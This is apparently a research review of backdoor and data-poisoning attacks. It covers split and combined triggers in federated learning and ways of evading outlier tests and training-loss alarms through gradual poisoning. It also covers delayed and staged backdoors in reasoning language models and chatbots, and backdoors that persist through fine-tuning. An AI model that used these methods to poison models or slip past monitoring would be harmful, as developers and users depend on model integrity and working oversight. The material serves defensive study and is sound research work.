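The full combination attack adds overlapping pieces. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, wanted a backdoor that would survive longer once the attackers had stopped, and they gave each malicious client a different combination of parts. With four parts there are four single parts, six pairs and four triples:

$$\binom{4}{1}+\binom{4}{2}+\binom{4}{3} = 4+6+4 = 14 = 2^4-2$$

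The formula subtracts two because it leaves out the empty combination, which is a clean picture, and the whole trigger, which the attacker saves for after training. The attack therefore needs 14 malicious clients instead of four. In the linear score, a client that trains on a pair of bars reinforces both at once, and several clients reinforce each bar.

Liu and colleagues compared this with the original split attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 16 classes of German traffic signs. Each malicious client submitted one scaled update, and the two attacks altered the same total number of pixels. These are the success rates after 120 further rounds with only honest clients:

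| Dataset | Four single parts | All 14 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.64% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.72% | 79.52% |
| Traffic signs | 0.95% | 57.78% |

The combination attack again had more clients and more poisoned updates. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this with two more versions of the original attack. One spread the same number of altered pixels over 14 rounds with four clients, and the other used 14 clients over 14 rounds. They concluded that the combinations and the extra rounds both made the backdoor last longer, but that the effect of the extra clients was uncertain.

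The gain is smaller when the combinations and the whole trigger are compared using the same 14 attackers. Lian and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the combinations beat the whole trigger by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 clean rounds. Going from one attacker to 14 added 48.7 and 58.2 points, respectively. The combinations seem to help the backdoor last, at least on that dataset, but the number of attackers matters far more.

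Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SADBA*, object that the method does not scale. In a large federation, a small trigger has little influence on the model, so an attacker would want a larger trigger with more parts. Each combination of parts needs its own malicious client, and $m$ parts give $2^m-2$ combinations, which is 14 for four parts, 62 for six and 510 for nine. Going back to one part per client avoids the exponential growth but may weaken the attack.

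Their alternative divides a sample of the combinations evenly among however many clients the attacker has. They claim that with nine parts it reduces the minimum share of malicious clients by up to 98.2%, which matches a drop from 510 clients to nine. It also picks more effective examples to poison and a better place for the trigger in each picture, so a higher success rate alone would not show that the choice of combinations was responsible.

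Even with enough clients, an attacker who splits a trigger into smaller parts faces a tradeoff. According to *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025), smaller parts make each client look less unusual but weaken the attack, and making up for this with more poisoned examples can cause visible anomalies when the server combines the updates.

### What outlier tests on the server measure

A server-side outlier test compares clients' updates and might look at their distance from one another, their direction or their size. The case for splitting is that a client with a small piece of the trigger has to change the model less, so its update should look more ordinary. Xie and colleagues supported this by measuring the distance between each malicious update and the geometric median of all the updates. The split attackers' updates were closer on every dataset.

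Splitting does not guarantee a smaller update, however. In the linear example, a client with one bar raises a single weight by 8 in the first round, so its update has length 8. A client with the whole trigger raises four weights by 2 each, for a length of $\sqrt{4\times 2^2}=4$. The split client's update is twice as long because its one weight must supply the increase that the other client spreads over four. If both clients instead stop after one small training step, the whole-trigger client moves four weights by the same small amount and the split client moves only one, so the split update is half as long. Which update is larger depends on how long the attackers train and what they are aiming for.

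The split attack fared worse in later experiments with other defences. Lian and colleagues tried three outlier tests. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. FLAME groups the updates, discards the ones that stand apart, limits the size of the rest and adds noise. FLTrust scores each update by how well it agrees with one the server computes on a small clean dataset. They also tried limiting the size of all updates and adding noise, without rejecting any. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers in both versions of the attack, the results were as follows.

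| Defence | Success rate, whole trigger | Success rate, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole trigger | Malicious updates accepted, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Size limit and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

All three tests accepted slightly fewer of the split updates, and the split attack did worse under each of them. On two simpler image collections, the three tests reduced the success rate of both attacks to below 3%. FLAME accepted slightly more split updates there, but too few for the backdoor to work. These experiments did not include RFA or FoolsGold, so they do not directly contradict the original results, but they make it hard to claim that splitting evades outlier tests in general.

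Liu and colleagues did not run outlier tests on the full combination attack. They considered such tests impractical in federated learning because the tests often need the raw data or the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. They instead tested two defenses, a size limit and added noise, and concluded that the attack withstood both. Their results do not clearly support this conclusion, since a tighter size limit weakened the backdoor and barely affected clean accuracy.

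Attackers can also alter the updates directly. Some of the attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed shrink or rotate each malicious update while preserving the sum of the malicious updates. Because the server adds the updates together, the effect on the global model stays the same, but a test that examines one client at a time is less likely to detect the attack. This works with either a whole or a split trigger. Comparing clients over many rounds provides another chance to detect a pattern.

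### What splitting does to the training loss

The results above do not show whether splitting a trigger made the training loss smoother. Xie and colleagues measured the weights that FoolsGold assigned and the distances between updates. Liu and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy under a size limit and noise, and Lian and colleagues measured attack success and the share of malicious updates that each test accepted. Feng and colleagues use a loss only to help the attackers. The malicious clients compare their losses on the poisoned data so that those lagging behind can train harder, and the server does not see these losses.

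There is little reason to expect splitting the trigger to make the loss smoother. Suppose one developer holds all the data, and the model has not yet learned any part of the trigger. In the linear example, a frog labelled "bird" scores −5 whether it carries one bar or four, so its loss is $\ln(1+e^5)=5.01$. If clean examples have an average loss of 0.10 and 1% of the data is poisoned, the aggregate loss rises by 0.049 with or without splitting. If the attacker keeps the total number of altered pixels constant, the split version needs four times as many poisoned pictures, and the aggregate loss rises by 0.196.

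The rise would probably last longer too. Each poisoned picture now contains one bar instead of four, and each bar appears in only a quarter of the poisoned pictures. With the same number of poisoned pictures, their scores in the linear example initially climb sixteen times more slowly. A defender who averages the loss over a long window would have more time to notice the rise, but a method such as Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for a fast fall in per-sample loss, might do worse. This arithmetic ignores anything a deep network could share between the bars, so settling the question would require an experiment that measures per-sample losses.

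In federated learning, the single-update version of the attack can be very abrupt. Xie and colleagues reported that, at one strong scaling setting, the global model's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet dropped to 2.75% in the round of the attack. A server that checked each new global model on its own clean data could hardly miss a drop that large, and the loss on those data would almost certainly jump too. Liu and colleagues also saw a dip during the injection, then a recovery. Attackers can use weaker scaling, or avoid the problem by sending unscaled updates over many rounds, but the smoother curve then comes from the slower schedule.

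### Designs that resemble a split trigger

A sub-trigger can be any part of a trigger that the attacker trains the model on separately from the other parts, not only a patch in a picture. Some of the attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed give each client a different piece of a graph, and one gives each client a different slice of time within a recording. These count as split triggers because the attacker later combines the pieces into one input.

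An attacker may want a backdoor that works only when every part of the trigger is present, so that an accidental match with one part does not set it off. Attackers usually teach this by training the model on the whole trigger with the false label and on incomplete triggers with their true labels. The model learns the hidden behaviour from the whole trigger, and the separate parts appear only as counterexamples. Training on sub-triggers does not seem to produce this kind of backdoor. Lian and colleagues looked for models in which the whole trigger succeeded at least 80% of the time and every incomplete combination at most 20%, and found none.

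LOTUS, an attack on image classifiers that Cheng, Tao and colleagues published in 2024, divides the inputs instead of the trigger. A secret rule sorts the pictures of the attacked class into groups, and each group has its own complete trigger rather than a sub-trigger. The attacker also trains the model to ignore a trigger on pictures from the wrong group. Defences that search for one pattern that works on every picture therefore have more trouble finding the backdoor.

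A model can also contain several independent triggers. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) separates these from the distributed attack on the grounds that they cannot combine into a stronger trigger. The seven attacks that Alex and colleagues planted together in CIFAR-10 used independent triggers, as do some federated attacks in which each malicious client has its own trigger and target class. The distinction is clear in the training data but less clear in the finished model. After split training, a single part often works almost as well as the whole trigger, so a defender who finds and removes the whole trigger should also test the parts.

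Chain-of-Trigger (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) targets agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. An initial trigger starts the sequence, and further triggers in the agent's environment, such as on the pages it visits, each steer the next step away from the user's task. Spreading triggers over time while the agent is in use is different from planting the backdoor gradually in training. The triggers in the chain would be sub-triggers only if the attacker also trained the model on them separately.

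## Introducing a backdoor in small steps

An attacker who introduces a backdoor gradually hopes that no single step will be big enough to set off an alarm. Security researchers tried this idea on network monitors several years before research on backdoors in neural networks began.

### The boiling frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, in a large backbone network. The detector records the traffic on each link every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and treats the four strongest directions as normal traffic. The part of a new measurement that these directions do not explain is the residual. If its squared length exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The operator retrains the detector every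 week on the previous week's measurements, leaving out any that the detector flagged.

The attacker first sends junk traffic, or "chaff", along the route of the future attack. Traffic on that route then varies more, so the detector's normal directions turn towards it at the next retraining. As an invented example, suppose a flood adds 10 units of traffic and the alarm goes off when the squared length of the residual exceeds 40. If the route is at right angles to the normal directions, the whole flood is in the residual, and the squared length is 100, which sets off the alarm. If the normal directions have turned to 30 degrees from the route, the residual is only $10 \times \sin 30° = 5$. Its square is 25, so the detector misses the flood.

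Rubinstein and colleagues first ran this as a one-week attack on real traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. Adding enough chaff (junk traffic) to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. Raising it by about 18% hid half of the attacks.

The slower version is called the "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up gradually. The attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week. The operator discards whatever the detector flags, but the remaining chaff becomes training data, so the next week's detector tolerates slightly more. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

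The experiment also tested stealth by measuring how much of the chaff the detector rejected. With weekly growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, the detector rejected about 5% of the chaff throughout. With 15% growth, it rejected a larger share at first, but after a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same level. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that growth of 2–5% a week goes unnoticed. However, an operator who investigated every alarm would still have found some of the chaff.

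They also say the slow attack needs far less chaff than the one-week attack. If the 5% increases compound, however, traffic in the third week is about 16% above its original level, not much less than the 18% for the one-week attack, so the slow attack's main advantage would be its smaller steps. The comparison is rough in any case, because the slow attack ran on simulated traffic, as the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently.

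Using more principal components does not stop the poisoning, as the same group had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). *ANTIDOTE* proposes a detector that finds directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. A few extreme values hardly move a median, and poisoning had little effect on this detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for a different detector. An unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but constraints such as limited control over the traffic can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

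The poisoned network detector has a blind spot for a whole route rather than a backdoor with a chosen trigger. But its baseline shifts like that of a loss alarm that compares each stretch of training with the one before. Such an alarm also treats a slightly raised loss as normal and measures the next rise from there. Loss monitoring may be easier to evade, because the extra loss from poisoned examples fades as the model learns them, while the chaff has to keep growing.

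### How quickly a model learns the backdoor

Small steps in the poisoning do not guarantee small steps in what the model learns. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied the relationship by giving the poisoned data a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For each value of $\beta$, they looked for the model that minimises

$$L(\text{clean}) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned}) + \lambda\,\Omega$$

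At $\beta=0$ the poisoned data have no weight in training, and at $\beta=1$ they have full weight. The last term is a regularisation penalty $\Omega$ on complex models, with strength $\lambda$. A backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss against $\beta$, measured on test inputs with the trigger and using the attacker's label as the correct one. If the curve falls steeply near $\beta=0$, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned data have little weight.

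A model with a single weight $w$ shows what determines the slope. Suppose the attacker wants it to output 1 on triggered inputs, and it outputs $\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. With a poisoning rate of $\varepsilon$ and squared error as the loss, training minimises

$$\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon(1-\alpha w)^2+\tfrac12\lambda w^2$$

and the output on triggered inputs is

$$\alpha w=\frac{\beta\varepsilon\alpha^2}{\beta\varepsilon\alpha^2+\lambda}$$

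The slope of the loss $\tfrac12(1-\alpha w)^2$ at $\beta=0$ is $-\varepsilon\alpha^2/\lambda$. More poison or a stronger trigger makes this slope steeper, and more regularisation makes it flatter. With $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=\lambda=0.01$, the output is 0.09 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=1$. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 raises these outputs to 0.5 and 0.91, so the less regularised model learns as much at $\beta=0.1$ as the other does at $\beta=1$.

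Cinà and colleagues saw all three effects. They tested simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1%, 10% or 20% of the data poisoned, and larger neural networks on ten classes. Some strongly regularised classifiers did well on clean images and hardly learned the backdoor, although fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger or more visible. For models flexible enough to learn both tasks, the loss on clean test data stayed almost constant as $\beta$ rose. A defender who monitors only that loss would see little change, whether the model learned the backdoor suddenly or gradually.

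For the neural networks, they estimated the slope by training once at $\beta=0$ and once at a higher value. They used an arctangent to put the slopes on a scale from −1 to 1, and nearly all the results are close to 1. Undoing this scaling gives the fall in loss itself. The figures below are for ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Weight $\beta$ on the poisoned data | Fall in triggered loss, 10 epochs | Fall in triggered loss, 50 epochs |
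|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Most of the fall happens by $\beta=0.1$. The same calculation for all eight reported network settings shows that a tenth of the weight produces between two-thirds and nearly all of the fall at full weight. If an attacker raised the weight in ten equal steps, the model might therefore do most of its learning in the first step.

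This evidence is only suggestive, because each point comes from a separate model trained with a fixed $\beta$. Cinà and colleagues did not raise the weight during a single run or test a loss alarm. A steep initial slope is also a poor guide to how well the finished backdoor works. After 10 epochs, ResNet-18 had the same slope at $\beta=0.01$ with 5% and 15% poison, but at full weight the attack success rate was 41.6% with 5% poison and 88.0% with 15%.

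### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

An attacker could also make the trigger stronger at each step, for example by starting with a faint yellow square. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) shows that a stronger training trigger can produce a weaker backdoor. The paper assumes that the attacker can choose any trigger strength for the training data but has to use a fixed strength when activating the backdoor later, much as the size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited.

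The single-weight model gives the same result. At full weight ($\beta=1$), training settles on

$$w=\frac{\varepsilon\alpha}{\varepsilon\alpha^2+\lambda}$$

With $\varepsilon=\lambda=0.01$, $w$ is 0.235 for a training trigger of strength 0.25. It rises to 0.5 at strength 1 and falls back to 0.235 at strength 4. If the attacker later presents a trigger of strength 1, the model's response equals $w$, so a training trigger of strength 1 works best. With a stronger training trigger, a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and training does not increase it further. Cinà and colleagues found that larger triggers helped the attacker, but they used the same size in training and testing, where the response is $\alpha w$ and keeps rising with $\alpha$.

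Flynn and colleagues proved the result for a much richer case. Their data have two classes, each a cloud of points with a normal distribution, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attacker poisons examples from one class only. The theory covers linear classifiers with regularisation. With squared error, the model's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

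$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The sensitivity peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines. Stronger training triggers also improved clean accuracy, because the model could fit the poisoned examples more easily and concentrate on the ordinary task. Checking clean accuracy would therefore not reveal a strong training trigger.

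They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with 5% poison and a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in the corner. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack success rate peaked at an intermediate trigger strength. The attack also worked best when the trigger pointed in a direction along which ordinary images vary little.

More poison moves the peak towards weaker triggers. In the single-weight model, the best strength is $\sqrt{\lambda/\varepsilon}$, so four times as much poison halves it. The formula from Flynn and colleagues also implies that extra poison can slightly reduce sensitivity when the trigger is very strong. If the two quantities describing the data both equal 1 and the trigger strength is 10, the sensitivity is 0.133 at a poisoning rate of 10%, 0.137 at 20% and 0.133 at 40%. It is unclear whether the attack would succeed less often, because more poison also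 weakens what the model learns about the ordinary task, which helps the attacker.

An attacker who keeps strengthening the trigger during training could go past the best strength. But the theory describes models trained on one fixed strength, and a model that had already learned the faint trigger might remain somewhat sensitive to it.

### Ten small steps on a loss curve

In the earlier calculation, a sudden jump from zero to 1% poison raised the invented classifier's average loss by 0.069. That is 11 standard errors for a defender who averages the loss over windows of 4,096 examples, where the standard error is 0.00625.

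Now suppose the attacker raises the poisoning rate in ten equal steps, one per window. Each step adds 0.0069, or 1.1 standard errors. Suppose also that the model learns fast enough to halve the existing excess before each new window. The excess $E$ then follows

$$E_{t+1}=\tfrac12E_t+0.0069$$

It goes from 0.0069 to 0.0104 and 0.0121 and approaches 0.0138, or 2.2 standard errors. It never comes close to 0.069.

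Whether introducing the backdoor in small steps hides the attack depends on the alarm's baseline. One possible alarm goes off when a window's average loss is three standard errors above the known clean loss. The expected excess loss stays below this threshold, but noise pushes some windows over it. Once the excess is near its limit, about one window in five sets off the alarm. Over the ten steps, the chance of at least one alarm is about 85%, compared with about 1% on clean data.

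An alarm for sudden changes compares each window with the previous one. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\times0.00625=0.0088$. The first step raises the difference by 0.0069, and later steps raise it by less. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance of an alarm over all ten steps is about 3%. The sudden start raises the difference by 7.8 standard errors and almost certainly triggers the alarm. As in the boiling frog attack, the small steps avoid detection mainly because the baseline moves with them. In practice, a defender rarely knows what the clean loss should be at a given point in training, so a fixed baseline may not be available.

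These figures assume that the noise is roughly normal and that the attacker puts the planned number of poisoned examples into every window. They also assume that learning does not carry over between steps, so each new batch of poison starts at a loss of 7.0. The last assumption fits an attacker who introduces an unrelated sub-trigger at each step. If every step uses the same trigger, later examples start with a lower loss. The figures also depend on how fast the model learns.

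| Schedule and assumption | Highest expected excess | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| All the poison at once | 0.069 | 11.0 |
| Ten steps, no carry-over, excess halves per window | 0.0138 | 2.2 |
| Ten steps, no carry-over, excess falls by a tenth per window | 0.045 | 7.2 |
| Ten steps, same trigger, extra loss per example halves per window | 0.0069 | 1.1 |
| Ten steps, same trigger, learning speed proportional to the poisoning rate | 0.018 | 2.9 |

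In the last case, the extra loss per poisoned example halves in one window at the full 1% but takes ten windows at 0.1%. This is probably more realistic than a constant speed, since a model with fewer poisoned examples has fewer chances to learn from them. The attacker then gains much less from starting slowly, and the excess peaks at the fourth step.

If there is no carry-over and the excess halves each window, the total excess over all windows is 0.138 whether the poison is added at once or in ten steps. Adding it in steps spreads the excess over a longer period, which helps the attacker avoid an alarm for sudden changes but helps less against a test that adds up small deviations.

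The calculation applies only when the attacker raises the number of poisoned examples. Starting with a faint or incomplete trigger has the same problem as splitting the trigger. The false labels raise the loss by the full amount from the start, and the rise may last longer because the trigger is harder to learn. If the attacker instead raises the weight of the poisoned examples, the rise looks small in a weighted average, but a defender who plots the unweighted loss sees all of it from the start.

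An attacker also needs some control over the order of the data. Someone who runs the training has that control, but they can also choose which loss curve the victim sees, so they have less need for small steps. Small steps are more useful when a developer keeps training on data that outsiders supply over time, as the operator in the boiling frog experiment did.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a gradually introduced backdoor and an abrupt one, with the same total amount of poison, against an alarm on sudden changes in training loss. The same is true of attacks that train on sub-triggers. The claim that these methods hide a backdoor from a loss alarm therefore rests on inference from related results.

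The boiling frog experiment comes closest to testing whether gradual poisoning is harder to detect, since it compared slow and fast poisoning against a working alarm. But the two attacks ran on different data with different total amounts of chaff, and the alarm measured network traffic rather than training loss. The learning curves and the trigger theory describe how strongly finished models respond to a trigger, not how the loss changes during training. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a language-model backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This suggests that a slow schedule need not weaken the attack much, but they did not test whether it would make the attack harder to detect.

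A direct test would train copies of one model on the same poisoned examples, introducing them abruptly in some runs and gradually in others. The experimenters would first set the loss alarm's threshold on clean training runs, so that both schedules had the same rate of false alarms. They would need several runs of each schedule, because a single loss curve can spike by chance. They would also have to compare the final attack success rates, since a gradual schedule might set off fewer alarms only because the model had learned less of the backdoor.

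Timing could bias that last comparison. With a gradual schedule, more of the poisoned examples arrive late, so the model has less clean training afterwards to forget them. Measuring both backdoors after the same amount of clean training would reduce the problem. Using the same trigger throughout in some runs and separate sub-triggers in others would also help, since the calculation above gives quite different results depending on how much learning carries over.

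### Backdoors that activate gradually

In gradual activation, the backdoor is complete before the model is used, and its effect grows as more triggers appear in the model's input. The attacker may have planted the backdoor in a single step.

Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, built such a backdoor for language models that solve problems step by step. It has four stages:

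| Stage | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Leaves out a necessary step | Correct |
| 3 | Contains an error | Correct |
| 4 | Contains an error | Wrong |

A program outside the model, called the stage controller, counts how many different triggers have appeared in the requests so far. The triggers are harmless terms that fit naturally into a question, and repeating one does not raise the count. If the thresholds were three, five and seven, the third new trigger would start stage 2, the fifth would start stage 3, and the seventh would start stage 4. The controller adds a hidden token for the current stage to the model's input. A request without a trigger gets a normal answer.

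Imu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples from all four stages together, each with the hidden token for its stage. They used the same visible triggers throughout so that the model would rely on the hidden token to tell the stages apart. The gradual part of the attack comes entirely from the controller's counting, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether introducing a backdoor gradually makes the training loss smoother.

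The attack also requires more access than data poisoning, since the attacker must change both the model and the software that processes its input. Its main advantage comes during use, because the answers in stages 2 and 3 are still correct and a defender who checks only the answers would miss the faulty reasoning.

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates only after a delay. The attacker adds a small logic module to a pretrained model during packaging or distribution. The module counts triggers and suppresses the malicious behaviour until the count reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, a financial chatbot responds normally the first 10,000 times it is asked a common question about a stock, then starts recommending the stock.

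Ding and colleagues tested a prototype on four text classification tasks. Clean accuracy stayed above 94%, and the attack success rate was about 99% after activation. They argue that the delay lets attackers use everyday words as triggers, because the model can process them many times without misbehaving. However, their experiments used rare words, so the results support this claim less directly.

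The attacker in this scenario doesn't control the original training data or any later fine-tuning. The malicious behaviour comes from the added module, so the developer's original training loss contains no sign of it.

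## How long the backdoors last

Introducing a backdoor gradually might also make it harder to remove through further training. Persistence is how much of a backdoor's attack success rate survives further training after the poisoning stops. To measure it, researchers keep training the model on clean data and test it with triggered inputs after each round, step or update. They then plot the success rate against the time since the last poisoned example.

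Papers usually reduce the curve to one number, but they calculate it differently. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) counts the updates during which the success rate stays above a threshold of 50%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the success rate after further training by the rate before it. This ratio can give a weak attack a higher score than a stronger one. On a language model with about a billion parameters, an attack that edits the weights directly went from 49% to 53% during clean fine-tuning and scored 100% for persistence. Another attack, with a trigger chosen to be easy to learn, fell from 100% to 77% and scored 77%, although it still worked on far more triggered prompts than the first.

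Thresholds have a different problem. If the success rate starts at $A_0$ and decays exponentially at a rate $k$ per round, it reaches the threshold $\gamma$ after

$$T=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{A_0}{\gamma}$$

rounds. With $k=0.02$ and a threshold of 25%, a backdoor that starts at 77% lasts 56 rounds and one that starts at 57% lasts 41, even though both decay at the same rate. A gradual schedule could therefore change the survival time just by making the backdoor stronger or weaker to begin with.

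### Why clean training erodes a backdoor

Clean data do not contain the trigger, so it is not obvious why training on them should remove the backdoor. The theory of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues assumes a strongly convex loss, which means that the clean data have a single best setting of the weights and that training pulls every weight towards it. Suppose the backdoor has moved one weight a distance $d$ from its best clean value, and the clean loss rises by $\tfrac12\sigma d^2$ as a result. Each training step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

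$$d_{t+1}=(1-\eta\sigma)\,d_t$$

With $\eta\sigma=0.01$, half of the displacement is gone after 69 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, this takes seven steps. In the full theory, a larger share of poisoned data can move the model further from the clean optimum, and it then takes longer to return.

If $\sigma$ is zero, the clean data do not constrain the weight, and the displacement never shrinks. Strong convexity rules out this case, but a deep network may have many weights, or combinations of weights, that later training hardly changes.

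Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They planted a backdoor once, usually with 10% poisoned data, and then updated the model on clean data that kept changing. The digits were rotated by another 4 degrees at each update, and the colours in the CIFAR-10 pictures shifted. All three attacks they tested became less successful as the updates went on. Backdoors lasted longer when their triggers were more visible and when the data changed more slowly. Adding more poisoned data made them last longer only up to a point. Beyond that, they lasted for less time, and survival time eventually fell to zero for every attack and dataset, which the theory does not predict.

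Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, offer a more recent explanation for language models. When they shifted the weights of backdoored models in controlled directions, the loss on the backdoor task was low only in a narrow region with steep sides, known as a sharp minimum. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a modest distance, but that is enough to leave the region. Suppose, for illustration, that the backdoor loss rises by $\tfrac12 h d^2$ at a distance $d$ from its minimum, where $h$ is the curvature. A drift of 0.5 then adds 0.125 to the loss if $h$ is 1, and 5 if $h$ is 40.

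Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, blended the weights of a backdoored model with those of its fine-tuned version in varying proportions. As the share of the fine-tuned version grew, the loss on clean pictures barely changed, but the loss on triggered pictures rose and the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero.

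$\sigma$ and the learning rate determine how far clean training moves the weights, and $h$ determines how much that movement weakens the backdoor. Gradual introduction could slow the decay only if it put the backdoor in weights that clean training moves less, or in a flatter region.

### Sparse and continuous poisoning

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares two poisoning schedules in federated learning. Four clients, representing agencies with their own surveillance cameras, train a shared model to distinguish normal videos from videos of crimes and accidents. A pretrained network first turns each video into 1,024 numbers. The malicious client has the most data, with 582 of the clients' 1,520 videos.

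The trigger is low light, which occurs naturally in some videos. The malicious client relabels its dark videos of crimes and accidents as normal and trains on them along with its clean videos. It then keeps only its updates to the weights that change least, because honest clients are less likely to overwrite those later. The share of weights it keeps, called the mask ratio, ranged from 5% to 25%.

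Both schedules began at round 50 of 1,000. A continuous attacker poisoned round after round, while a sparse attacker poisoned intermittently. Kaur and colleagues call the sparse schedule "gradual", but this report uses that word for attacks in which the amount of poison rises in steps, which it does not do here. They tested both schedules at five mask ratios, combining updates with either Federated Averaging or FedProx, which also penalises clients for moving far from the global model. They ran each of the 20 configurations five times. The table gives averages over the mask ratios. The success rate is the share of dark crime and accident videos that the model labels normal.

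| | Averaging, sparse | Averaging, continuous | FedProx, sparse | FedProx, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in clean accuracy during the attack | 1.66% | 7.51% | 1.03% | 4.23% |
| Peak attack success rate | 56.7% | 77.1% | 54.2% | 72.6% |
| Rounds to settle below 25% | 120 | 82 | 119 | 136 |
| Total rounds at or above 25% | 336 | 301 | 308 | 316 |

The sparse attacks were weaker but disturbed the model less. Kaur and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if clean accuracy drops by less than 5%, since it fluctuates by 2–3% anyway. All the sparse attacks met this criterion. But the criterion is based on the global model's accuracy on the server's test videos, so it does not show whether an alarm on the training loss would have gone off.

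In the paper's most striking result on persistence, a sparse backdoor took 250 rounds to settle below 25%, compared with 53 for a continuous one. That result comes from a single setting, Federated Averaging with a mask ratio of 5%. At the other four ratios, sparse backdoors took 127, 58, 55 and 111 rounds, an average of 88, while continuous ones took 81, 70, 95 and 110 in the same order, an average of 89. Under FedProx, the continuous backdoor took longer to settle at four of the five ratios.

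The settling time of 53 rounds is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, a backdoor has settled when its success rate falls below the threshold and stays there. But the same continuous backdoor was at or above 25% in 290 of the rounds after the attack, which would be impossible if it had stayed below 25% from round 53. Perhaps the settling time comes from smoothed values, or the five runs were averaged differently for the two measures. The sparse attack still lasts longer in this setting by the number of rounds at or above 25%, but by 382 to 290.

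Some of the long tail may not be due to the backdoor. A model that nobody has attacked would also miss some crimes in dark videos, and Kaur and colleagues do not report how many. If that ordinary error rate is close to 25%, the settling time is extremely sensitive to it. Suppose the success rate starts at 57% and its distance from the ordinary error rate shrinks by 5% a round. The success rate then falls below 25% in round 48 if the ordinary error rate is 22%, and in round 113 if the ordinary error rate is 24.9%. This problem should be smaller at higher thresholds, where the ranking of the two kinds of attack reverses. Under Federated Averaging, the success rate was at least 50% for an average of 2.6 rounds after the sparse attacks and 7.6 rounds after the continuous ones.

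The paper does not say how many poisoned updates each schedule used or whether the totals were equal. If the two attack phases were equally long, the sparse attacker sent fewer. A backdoor that lasted about as long with fewer updates would be notable, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of spacing updates out from the effect of sending fewer.

### Attacks designed to last

Other attacks make a backdoor persistent without introducing it slowly. Cui and colleagues' method, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger so that clean training reinforces the backdoor. A small training step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

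$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\;g_b\cdot g_c$$

where $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the clean task also lowers the backdoor loss. P-Trojan searches for a trigger that brings them closer together, measured at the model's last layer, and then poisons the model in the ordinary way.

Cui and colleagues tested a backdoor on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It made the models refuse to answer in a sentiment classification task. After the models were fine-tuned on clean sentiment data and then on mathematics and programming, the backdoor kept 99% to 100% of its original success rate. However, the second round of fine-tuning also included clean sentiment data. Without that data, the success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%.

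In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks while the training algorithm tries to preserve what it learned earlier. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that three ordinary backdoors planted during the first task failed after two or three more tasks. Their own attack puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most to the first task, because later training tends to change them little. The attacker controls the training of only one task. With six continual-learning algorithms on small image datasets, the attack's success rate was mostly above 90% and never below 82%.

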